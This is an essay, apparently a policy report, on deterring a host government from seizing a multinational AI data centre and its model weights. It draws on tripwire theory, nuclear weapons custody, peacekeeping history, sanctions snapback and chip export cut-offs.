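A state that loses a uranium plant has to build another, but anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them. This makes a balance easier to build and also easier to upset. Each partner could keep an encrypted copy in advance, so that a host could not deprive the others of the model by seizing one data centre. But a host that can read the weights can send a copy to chips elsewhere, and partners who later recover or wreck the site will not regain control of the model. Thieves could also upset the balance by copying the weights, with no seizure to alert the partners.

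The time from seizure to use may also be much shorter for AI. In 1946, a host that seized a plant would have needed a year of chemistry and engineering to make a useful number of bombs. A trained model is already finished and may be running when the soldiers arrive. Training a better model could still take months, but if the host can read the weights of the seized one, it might put that model to a new use within days. The host's preparation time, *a*, would then be close to zero, and the partners would have almost no chance to act before the host could use the model.

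The host's lead can still be short if the partners have a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. If both sides need two days to get the model working, the lead equals *D*, the time the partners take to notice the seizure and decide what to do. Eight weeks of consultation would give the host an eight-week lead. Partners without a copy would also have to train a new model, which could add many months. With the split keys proposed for Intelsat for AGI, six governments would have to agree to unlock the copies, and they would need to settle beforehand what kind of seizure would lead them to do so.

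## Do guards from several countries deter a host?

Guards from several countries can help deter a host, mostly because of what they could do to the hardware in the first minutes of a seizure. There is only weak evidence for the better-known argument that killing guards would bring their governments into a war. A host can also capture guards and threaten them, which may leave the partners less willing to punish it than if they had sent nobody.

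### What guards can do

Armed guards at the doors of a data centre delay entry, which is a form of deterrence by denial. The host's army is much closer than the partners' armies, so the delay lasts only a few hours and helps only if someone acts in that time.

The guards could disable the site by erasing the keys that decrypt the model weights or by wrecking the chips. That is also denial, and its effect can last after the guards have gone.

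Guards can also watch and report, which requires no weapons. Any response to a seizure depends on this, though reporting alone neither punishes nor denies anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes foreign inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Such inspections could start immediately, whereas most of the technical methods the paper surveys need years of research first. Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. From 1988 to 2001, under the treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, Washington and Moscow could each keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's country.

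Finally, guards are citizens of the partner states, and a host that wants to seize the building has to kill, capture or expel them. If that makes retaliation more likely, the guards act as a tripwire and deter by the threat of punishment.

By the earlier formula, a guard force can achieve much more through denial than through punishment when the prize is large. With a prize of 400, seizure was worth 150 to the host and staying in the agreement was worth 100. Guards who affected only the chance of punishment would have to raise it from 0.5 to 1 to deter the host. If they could disable the site, they would only have to raise the chance of denial from 0.3 to 0.425.

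### The Berlin garrison

The classic tripwire force was in West Berlin, a Western-held city surrounded by communist East Germany. Schelling counted 7,000 American troops there, or 12,000 with their allies, and asked in *Arms and Influence* what they could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. After their deaths, an American president could not treat the loss of the city as another country's problem, because America's reputation would be at stake and the public might demand revenge. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so even a garrison too small to defend the city could deter an attack.

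Alliance treaties, a seemingly cheaper alternative to guards, usually leave their signatories a way out, as Reiter and Poast (2021) point out in *The Truth About Tripwires*. The United States wrote loopholes into its own treaties after 1945, including the right to decide for itself what help would be appropriate. Reiter and Poast quote the strategist Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1961 that a tripwire is there to involve outside powers through something stronger than a contract, not to show that an attack has happened, since everyone would see that. Guards at a data centre would also have to show that a seizure had happened, because a host could take control quietly.

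Reiter and Poast doubt that the Berlin garrison deterred anything. In Soviet and East German records opened since Schelling wrote, leaders discussed refugees, the East German economy and the possibility of closing access to West Berlin, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. There was therefore no planned attack to deter. This removes the best-known success from the tripwire's record, but it doesn't prove that the garrison was useless, because leaders may never discuss an option they assume would mean war.

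### Why an attacker might ignore a tripwire

According to Reiter and Poast, a government can decide not to avenge its soldiers. American troops died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times the United States eventually withdrew without a public backlash. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

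An attacker that expects a response may still hope to win before it arrives. It can then dig in, so that a counter-attack would bring losses heavy enough to make the other side give up. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Reiter and Poast argue that the only reliable deterrent is a force large enough to change the local balance of power, or at least to slow the attacker down.

Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained, and American officials called the remaining force a "trip-wire". In April 1950, Kim promised victory within days and Stalin agreed to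 the invasion. Stalin wanted the war over before the Americans had "time to come to their senses".

The troop numbers alone cannot explain the decision, because the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb that year and the communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. But the invasion does show that deterrence can fail even when the punishment follows. The United States did send an army to Korea, but only after the war that the tripwire was supposed to prevent had begun.

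Reiter and Poast's other main case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. German generals expected Britain to join the war eventually but invaded anyway, because they thought British troops would arrive too late. Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial British force already in Belgium might have prevented the First World War, though nobody can test that. The generals' reasoning is better documented, and it suggests that even certain retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to win before it comes.

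A host would find a fait accompli easier than Stalin or the German generals did. It already governs the land around the data centre, and its troops could occupy the buildings in an afternoon. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. That was too fast for NATO to send help, and partners in an AI project would have even less time to respond.

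A host could also seize the hardware without killing any guards, and then fly them home. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, it ordered its troops to avoid British casualties, evidently hoping that this would make it easier for Britain to accept the loss. The troops captured the small garrison without killing any of its members, but Britain still sent a fleet and retook the islands, so a government may fight even when it has no deaths to avenge.

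### What surveys find

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether a tripwire changes public opinion. They showed 1,200 people, recruited online, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and varied 15 features at random. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) gives their results as changes in support for American intervention:

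| Feature of the scenario | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the attacked country, compared with none | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops, compared with none | about +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the attacked country | about +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | about +5 |
| Even odds of success, compared with near-certain success | about −6 |
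| Probable failure, compared with near-certain success | about −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | about −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | about −17 |

A few thousand troops had about as much effect as tens of thousands, which fits the idea of a tripwire, but both effects were small. Expected losses and the chance of winning mattered far more. This is discouraging for a data centre, because a war against a powerful host on its own territory would probably be long and bloody.

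However, the attackers in these scenarios had not attacked the American troops, and Schelling's argument depends on troops being killed. Musgrave and Ward studied attacks on troops in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation. They concluded that confidence in tripwires should be tempered until there is more research. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, discussed the work with them after the final article appeared in 2023 and went further, calling tripwires misguided.

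Earlier experiments suggest that deaths do make it harder for a leader to back down. Reiter and Poast cite one by Michael Tomz, in which participants read about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was higher when participants also read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Partners could use this effect by announcing beforehand how they would respond to an attack on the guards.

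None of these surveys can reproduce the days after a real attack, when the victims have been named and politicians are giving speeches. Opinion also depends on those speeches. Research that Reiter and Poast cite finds that revenge is a latent source of support for war that leaders can choose to activate. If a partner's government prefers to avoid a war, the guards' deaths probably won't force it into one.

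### The case for presence

Data on actual conflicts give more support to foreign deployments. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) examined American allies since the Second World War. Deterrence was stronger where more of America's military strength was on the ally's own territory, and it failed more often where more of that strength was nearby but outside. Troops who are nearby can stay out of a fight, which leaves more doubt about what the United States will do. This supports posting guards at the site rather than across the border. But the study measures shares of American military strength, including large forces that could fight as well as die, so it cannot show that a token force would work.

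*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small deployment makes it hard for the sending state not to respond if its troops are attacked, because of nationalism, which the dissertation treats as universal. If that is right, each country that contributes guards to a mixed force adds some deterrence, though a public may feel less strongly about a joint mission than about its own army.

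Reiter (2025) has since widened his criticism, arguing in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that governments rarely want to tie their hands, because they might be dragged into the wrong war. In his reading of the Cold War, Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not post small forces in Europe to tie their hands. Partners in an AI project would presumably be just as reluctant and would write ways out into their agreement. The host, as a party to the agreement, would know what they were.

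Analysts still disagree about the forces now in Europe. RUSI's *NATO 3.0* still lists acting as a tripwire among the functions of American troops there. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch research institute, accepts that NATO's multinational forces in the Baltic states reassure allies, but says reassurance alone has no military effect. All these forces protect a willing host from an outside enemy, whereas guards at a data centre would be protecting their own side's property from the host itself.

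### American nuclear weapons on allied soil

The United States has been in that position since the 1950s, when it began storing nuclear weapons in allied European countries. Allied pilots would have delivered some of them in a war, but American law required American personnel to keep custody until then. The guards therefore had to keep the weapons from the host as well as from the enemy.

In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found that this custody was weak. At one German base, fighter-bombers stood ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs already attached. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the committee, recalled that a single young American soldier with a rifle was guarding them. Agnew asked the soldier whether he would shoot the pilot or the bomb if somebody jumped into a plane and tried to leave, and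 learned that nobody had told him what to do.

The government's main remedy was to lock the weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the installation of coded devices, later known as permissive action links, on the nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces. The guards stayed, but a host that overpowered them would then have had a bomb it could not readily set off.

In July 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus and came close to war with Greece. Both countries hosted American nuclear weapons, and American officials feared that, despite the locks, one ally might take the weapons to use against the other. American personnel took bombs off allied aircraft on alert and moved other weapons into more secure storage. The following year, after Congress had stopped arms sales to Turkey, the Turkish government took control of American installations on its soil. It exempted NATO activities at Incirlik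 air base and left the nuclear weapons alone.

Some of the officers who tried to overthrow the Turkish government in July 2016 also operated from Incirlik. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the plotters' fighters, and the police arrested its Turkish commander after the coup failed. Outside analysts estimated that about 50 American nuclear bombs were in underground vaults there. The authorities temporarily closed the airspace and cut off the base's outside electricity for nearly a week, leaving the Americans to run on generators. As far as is publicly known, neither the plotters nor the government tried to reach the bombs.

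No host is known to have seized an American nuclear weapon, but the guards are only part of the reason. Most hosts relied on the United States for their defence and would have lost that by breaking in. The locks also made the weapons less valuable to seize. And the United States could take the weapons home when it lost confidence in a host, whereas a data centre can't be moved quickly. Incirlik shows that the danger may come from a faction within the host country, and that the officer responsible for the host's side of the base may belong to it.

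### How guards restrained the states that sent them

In Bosnia in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces gained power over the governments that had sent UN peacekeepers by capturing those peacekeepers. The Serbs were besieging Sarajevo, and lightly armed peacekeepers from many countries were scattered across Serb-held territory. On 25 and 26 May, NATO aircraft bombed Serb ammunition stores to enforce a ban on heavy weapons. The Serbs then took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage and chained some to likely targets in front of television cameras, and the bombing stopped.

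Something similar happened in July, when Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a UN-protected town with a few hundred Dutch soldiers in it. After a small air strike, the Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they had captured. The Dutch defence minister asked the UN to call off further strikes, the town fell, and Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys. At the end of August, NATO began a much larger bombing campaign. By then, UN commanders had moved their most exposed people out of Serb reach, and Britain, France and the Netherlands had brought in artillery.

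Killing peacekeepers can work as well as capturing them. In January 1994, an informant in Rwanda told the UN that extremists planned to murder Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent. They murdered ten in April, and Belgium withdrew, whereas the tripwire theory predicts that the deaths would have drawn it further in. Reiter and Poast cite both countries as cases where overpowering peacekeepers did not trigger the wider intervention that some advocates had expected.

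These missions had weak mandates, and the governments behind them had no vital interest in Bosnia or Rwanda. Partners would care much more about a project that might decide their own security, but their guards would be just as easy to surround. If capturing the guards lowered the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2 in the earlier example with a prize of 300, seizure would be worth 110 to the host instead of 80. Staying in is worth 100, so the host would seize the hardware only because the partners had posted guards.

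### Designing a guard force

A guard force at a data centre should therefore be small, hard to bypass and able to finish its main task before anyone can threaten it. Staffing twenty posts day and night takes about a hundred people, since each post needs four or five to cover shifts and leave. A hundred guards can make sure that nobody enters unseen, and they might delay an attack for the minutes needed to erase the keys, but they cannot hold off an army.

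The guards' rules on using force should settle the question that Agnew asked the sentry. Guards might warn intruders, close the doors, raise the alarm and erase the keys, then surrender rather than fight for a building that the host will get anyway. They should shoot only to protect lives or to gain time to disable the site. Once the keys are gone, threatening the guards cannot recover them, although the host could still use captives to discourage sanctions or an attack.

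If several governments must approve an order to erase the keys, the host can cut the telephone lines or frighten one government, as the Bosnian Serbs did. The people on site therefore need authority in advance. Governments dislike giving it, but they might accept a narrow order whose effects they can reverse. If the partners keep copies of the keys abroad, a mistaken erasure sets them back some days. If the guards can only wreck billions of euros' worth of chips, they will hesitate, and the host will count on that. However, erasing the keys leaves the host with working chips, on which it can train or run other models.

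Several nationalities make it harder for the host to buy or intimidate the whole force. Suppose five countries each send a contingent. Each contingent would carry out its orders in a seizure with probability 0.5, and in any year it might act by mistake with probability 0.02. The result depends on how many of them must act together:

| Contingents needed to erase the keys | Chance of erasure in a seizure | Chance of a mistake in a year |
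|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 81% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 50% | 0.008% |

Requiring two looks like a good compromise, but the probabilities are invented and the calculation assumes that the contingents act independently. A threat that frightens one government may frighten the others, and the same false report could mislead them all. The contingents should at least share each shift, so that the host cannot wait until only guards from friendly countries are on duty.

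The host can also cut off the guards' supplies, because they live on its territory. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads to West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. Partners could hardly do that against a host that controls its own airspace, so they would have to store food, water and fuel at the site and give the guards a satellite link. The guards cannot store enough energy to run the data centre, but the partners can have the chips hold the decryption keys for the weights only in memory that is erased when the power fails. A host that cut the electricity to force the guards out would then lose access to the weights too.

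Hosts normally keep the right to ask foreign troops to leave. In May 1967, Egypt told the UN to withdraw the peacekeepers who had separated it from Israel since the Suez war. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied part of the force, were willing to pull their troops out at once. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed to withdraw the force, and war began on 5 June. The peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in 1979 barred either state from demanding the removal of UN personnel unless the other agreed or all five permanent members of the Security Council approved. The Soviet Union then made a UN force impossible, so the parties created the independent Multinational Force and Observers, which has operated in the Sinai since 1982.

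A clause like that makes expelling the guards an unmistakable breach, though it cannot physically stop a host from doing so. A host can hardly remove a hundred foreigners by accident, and everyone can see when they left. Partners could agree that expulsion counts as seizure unless the host admits replacements within, say, three days. They would also need to set a minimum number of guards on duty, or the host could gradually shrink the force by denying visas. Partners who might have argued for eight weeks about whether a seizure had happened could then know within days. They would still have to decide separately how to respond, including whether to attack the empty site.

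In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and the following month announced that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments understood what this meant, but they had not agreed on a penalty beforehand, and the Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

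## Do sanctions agreed in advance deter a host?

Sanctions agreed in advance can make punishment quicker and harder to block, but they are unlikely to stop a host that expects to gain a great deal from seizing the hardware. Cutting off new AI chips is the most promising penalty because it also reduces that gain. But it works slowly, and a host may get much of what it wants in the first months.

### What partners gain by agreeing early

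Partners who wait until after a seizure to agree on sanctions, as governments did with North Korea, must argue about the penalty while the host is offering each of them a separate deal. If they agree beforehand, their ministries can draft the orders and their companies can look for other customers. The host can also see what it would lose, which is partly why Baruch wanted fixed penalties for atomic offences.

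Speed matters because a country adapts to sanctions that tighten slowly. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, gives the example of Russia, which used the years between the first Western sanctions in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to adapt its supply chains. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations introduced sanctions gradually and exempted oil. Imposing the complete penalty on the first day would give a host no time to adapt.

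However, a host that knows the penalty can prepare for it before the seizure. Germany spent the 1930s making its economy less dependent on imports, partly because the League of Nations might impose sanctions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that states that foresee a ban on advanced AI development might similarly stockpile chips. Partners would therefore have to watch the host's purchases as well as the shared site.

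An early agreement also makes it more awkward for a partner to defect. Any state that keeps trading with the host gains the business that the others give up, and one large defector can undo much of the harm the sanctions do to the host. If ten states must all take part and each independently does so with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten join is 35 percent. If three states control everything the host needs, only those three must take part, and the chance rises to 73 percent. This favours penalties that depend on few suppliers.

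None of this guarantees that the partners will act. A parliament can repeal its sanctions law, and a minister who wants to avoid a quarrel can decide that the host has not broken the agreement. Governments have also become wary of the harshest measures. Complete trade bans affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s but less than 0.1 percent since 2003, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*. They find that sanctions usually cost the states imposing them little, and one explanation is that those states tend to be larger than their targets. Partners imposing sanctions on an American or Chinese host would be smaller than their target.

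### How often sanctions work

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from 4 to 56 percent, largely because researchers count success differently. In the best-known study, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and 40 of 115 cases did.

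*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) accepted only five of those 40 cases as successes. Pape counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained the concession better. He found that force had decided 18 of the other cases and that the target had made no real concession in eight. Six more were ordinary trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three were unclear. One defence of the looser count, published in the online debating journal Cato Unbound, is that total victory is rare in diplomacy and even in war.

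*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) added threats that nobody had to carry out. Felbermayr's group uses the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases up to 2023 and judges success from statements by the sanctioning governments, which have reason to overstate it. The New York Times (2022) reported results from an earlier version of the database.

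| Count | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | 34% |
| Pape's recount | The same 115 | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, target gave in at least partly | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, also counting negotiated settlements | The 1,024 with a known outcome | 56% |
| Global Sanctions Database, goal at least partly achieved | Imposed sanctions since 1950 | About 50% |

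Morgan and colleagues found that, by their looser definition of success, threats succeeded in 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, compared with 37 percent of those in which sanctions followed. Threats alone accounted for 262 of the 576 successes. By the stricter definition, sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time when several states took part and 31 percent when one state acted alone. But nearly half of the cases were trade disputes, where the target had far less at stake than a host with a powerful AI system would.

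These rates are weak evidence of whether a penalty fixed in advance deters. Morgan's group deliberately left out standing threats, such as American laws that punish any state sponsoring terrorism. A country that was complying when such a law passed enters the data only if it later breaks the law, so a standing penalty that worked perfectly would produce no cases. The closest evidence comes from Felbermayr and colleagues, who found that sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one.

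The data are more relevant to whether sanctions could get a seized site back, and the record is discouraging. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, many economists expected sanctions to force it out within a year, but the United States and its allies went to war before that could be tested. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to hurt Russia's economy without making it leave. Narrow sanctions succeed less often than broad ones. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones, including those on a single sector. A ban on chip sales would be a single-sector sanction, although it would also deny the host something it needs.

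### A penalty that returns by default

The most ambitious automatic penalty so far was the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions in return. If any party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a new resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

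A permanent member can normally veto a penalty, but this arrangement let any one of them veto continued sanctions relief and so restore the penalty. Suppose each of the five permanent members would support punishing a breach with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Under the usual rule, all five must let the penalty through, and the chance of that is about 3 percent. If one supporter is enough, the chance is about 97 percent.

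Partners could use the same rule against a host that is a permanent member of the Security Council, because its veto could not block the sanctions. Getting such a host to agree to the rule would be harder. The Soviet Union refused in 1946 to give up its veto over atomic penalties, and when Russia accepted the snapback in 2015, the sanctions were on another country, Iran.

The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed it could still trigger the return of sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and most of the world ignored the American announcement that the sanctions were back. An agreement on AI hardware would have to specify whether a partner that has stopped paying, or has left, keeps the right to start the procedure.

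Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and went further in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the limit was 3.67 percent. Yet Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback only on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They waited partly because they could use it only once. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so the Europeans risked losing whatever restraint Iran still showed.

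By August 2025 there was less to lose by restoring the sanctions, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran had cut back its cooperation with inspectors. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let the inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They judged that Iran had not met these conditions. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes for and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

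Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had not followed the deal's own procedure for disputes, and in October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union restored its sanctions. But the Security Council oversees sanctions through a committee that works by consensus, so Russia and China can hamper enforcement even when they cannot legally block the sanctions. Iran recalled its ambassadors from London, Paris and Berlin, and in November it ended an inspection arrangement it had made in September.

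The snapback therefore solved the voting problem but not the others. It did not prevent the breach, although UN sanctions added less than the snapback's designers had intended because American sanctions had already hurt Iran badly since 2018. Partners could make their own version easier to use by dividing the penalty into parts, so that imposing the first doesn't end the agreement.

### A penalty written into law

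In 1962, Congress tried to bind the president to impose sanctions by passing the Hickenlooper Amendment. A foreign government that seized American-owned property had up to six months to take "appropriate steps" towards full and speedy compensation. If it did not, the president had to suspend aid and could not waive the requirement. The law also covered discriminatory taxes and operating rules that had the same effect as a seizure.

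Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was the first country to suffer the penalty. In 1962 it took over petrol stations and other property of two American oil companies, Esso and Caltex, for a new state corporation. The United States suspended aid in February 1963. Ceylon responded by giving the corporation control of the whole market for petroleum products from January 1964. The two sides reached a settlement in 1965, after voters elected a government friendlier to the companies.

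In October 1968, days after a coup, Peru's new military rulers sent troops to occupy the oilfields and refinery of the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey. They argued that the company had extracted oil unlawfully for decades and owed Peru $690 million, more than any compensation due to it. When the amendment's six-month deadline passed in April 1969, President Nixon's administration did not apply it, fearing that doing so would unite Peruvians behind the generals and endanger other American companies. The administration decided that talks, together with the company's appeal to the Peruvian authorities, counted as appropriate steps under the amendment. It then held back loans, which it could do without announcing a penalty.

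In 1973 Congress allowed presidents to waive the amendment. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored both Ceylon and Peru as successes, so we can't tell from their scores whether applying the law worked better than avoiding it. Both governments depended on American aid or loans, whereas a host of advanced AI hardware would probably be rich. But partners in an AI agreement could avoid imposing a penalty as easily as the administration did. If the penalty depends on whether the host has taken "appropriate steps" or is negotiating "in good faith", a partner that wants to avoid a confrontation can always say that the host has met the condition.

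### A seizure with compensation offered

Peru sent soldiers to an oilfield. A host could instead nationalise the data centre by decree and offer to pay for it, as Egypt did with the Suez Canal. Egypt owned the canal, but a company with mostly British and French shareholders had the right to run it until 1968. On 26 July 1956, a week after the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, President Nasser announced that Egypt was nationalising the company. Egyptian officials took over its offices while he was still speaking. Nasser promised the shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange for their shares.

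The day after Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal, British ministers admitted among themselves that, in narrow legal terms, he was only buying out the shareholders. They cared much more about who would control the canal, which carried most of their country's oil. Partners in an AI project would likewise care more about control of the hardware than about compensation.

Britain, France and the United States froze Egyptian funds within days of Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal, as Western governments later did with Russia's reserves. Egypt did not give the canal back. In mid-September the canal company told its foreign pilots to leave, expecting that ships could not pass without them. Only about 40 of the canal's roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. The pilots who stayed worked longer hours, and Egypt hired others from Greece, the Soviet Union and elsewhere. Traffic soon returned to nearly its normal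 level, which also weakened the argument that Egyptians could not be trusted to run the canal.

Losing its foreign staff would hurt an AI project more than it would hurt a canal, because a pilot can learn to navigate a canal in weeks, while the people who design large training runs have spent years on that work. But a host could keep a finished model running with far fewer of them.

The allies also disagreed about how far to go. The United States opposed the use of force, and many American-owned ships kept paying tolls to Egypt. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October. The United States refused to support the falling pound unless Britain stopped, and the fighting ended within days. Many historians give that financial pressure much of the credit, though Pape attributes the retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to pay the shareholders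 28.3 million Egyptian pounds.

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted the sanctions on Egypt as a success and estimated that they cost the country 3.4 percent of its national income. Pape counts them as a failure because Britain and France had demanded international control of the Suez Canal and its revenue, but by his account Nasser only agreed to let ships use their own pilots, under the final authority of an Egyptian pilot.

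### Where to put the trigger

Partners can avoid some of these arguments by tying the penalty to facts they can check, regardless of the host's laws or any offer to pay. These facts might include whether the partners' engineers can enter the building, who can change the administrators' passwords, and how much computing power each partner received last month. A decree transferring ownership would count as seizure even if nothing in the building had changed.

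To catch a host that takes computing power in small steps, a sanctions rule needs to compare deliveries with a fixed amount. Suppose the treaty gives a partner 10 percent of the site's computing power, and the host takes away one percentage point each month, citing a power shortage, then a security review, then urgent medical research. A rule triggered by a monthly fall of more than two points never applies, and after ten months the partner has nothing. A rule that compares each month's delivery with the treaty and allows a shortfall of up to three points applies in the fourth month. Since a power shortage may be real, partners could allow for one by requiring the host to cut its own use first.

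The penalty can grow with the shortfall. Partners might hold back the next delivery of chips if their share of computing falls three points short, and stop all supplies if the host seizes the hardware by decree. They can also make the first penalty automatic. Suppose the host's import licences for chips last three months and renew only if inspectors report that every partner has received its share. A host that expelled the inspectors would then lose its supply. But a loyal host could also lose its supply because of a mistaken report or a quarrelsome inspector, so it would want a quick appeal and enough chips in stock to cover the wait.

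American experts have recently suggested making public commitments less exact. In *AI Security Priorities*, their July agenda, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States declare a policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI systems. The policy would commit the government to responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, largely classified document would guide officials, but the public version would say less because rigid promises can force a government into an escalation it doesn't want. They also warn that naming assets as strategic could draw attention to their value and weaknesses.

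A vague threat suits a single government that trusts itself to decide later how to respond. Partners in a joint project have to reassure each other as well as warn the host, and each could interpret a vague promise in its own way. They could keep some details secret, such as which companies would stop deliveries first, but they need to agree openly on what counts as seizure.

The proposal by Gekker and colleagues does not cover a host that takes shared hardware. If the United States were the host, the policy might even protect the seizure. If partners used a kill switch on a data centre in Texas to enforce the treaty, Washington could call it sabotage of an American asset and threaten sanctions of its own.

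### Cutting off new chips

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars and other products. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of the company's chips. European carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and in November the Dutch minister suspended the order, but the dispute over the company continued.

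China's measure worked quickly because a car factory needs new chips every day, whereas a seized data centre can keep running on the chips it has.

The host will lose some chips to faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, the site would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. Losing software updates would also hurt the host gradually, because it could keep using the versions it had, though without fixes for newly discovered flaws or support for new kinds of model.

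A cut-off hurts a host mainly by letting everyone else move ahead. The computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, so it doubles about every nine months. Total capacity can grow at a different rate, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a similar 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a recent year.

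Suppose a host seizes hardware with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the world total doubles every nine months. The table shows how quickly the host's share would fall, and how much the decline depends on continued growth and on the host's own industry.

| Months after the seizure | Additions keep doubling | Additions stay at their initial level | Additions keep doubling, and the host makes 4% of them |
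|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 36 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

If the host cannot replace or add to its chips, its share falls to a sixteenth of its original size in three years. That takes away much of the prize without anyone attacking the site. A chip ban also costs the partners less than a general trade ban, because it covers only one kind of product, which they can sell to other customers while chips are scarce.

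Because the supply chain is so concentrated, only a few suppliers would need to cooperate. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so the host could not quickly replace those suppliers. Intelsat for AGI would include several of the countries important to the supply chain, but not Taiwan, where most of the factories are. The partners would therefore need help from a government outside the project.

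### Hosts that a cut-off may not deter

A host with its own chip industry can slow its decline. In the table's last column, a host that makes 4 percent of the world's new capacity has, after three years, seven times the share it would otherwise have. China is the obvious example, though its industry is still far from fully developed. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

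China would also have less to fear from a new cut-off, because it is already under American chip controls. Iacoviello observes that few people expect the restrictions on its access to chip-making technology to end soon, whatever China does. Partners who wanted China to host shared hardware would first have to promise it chips it cannot now buy, so that it would have something to lose.

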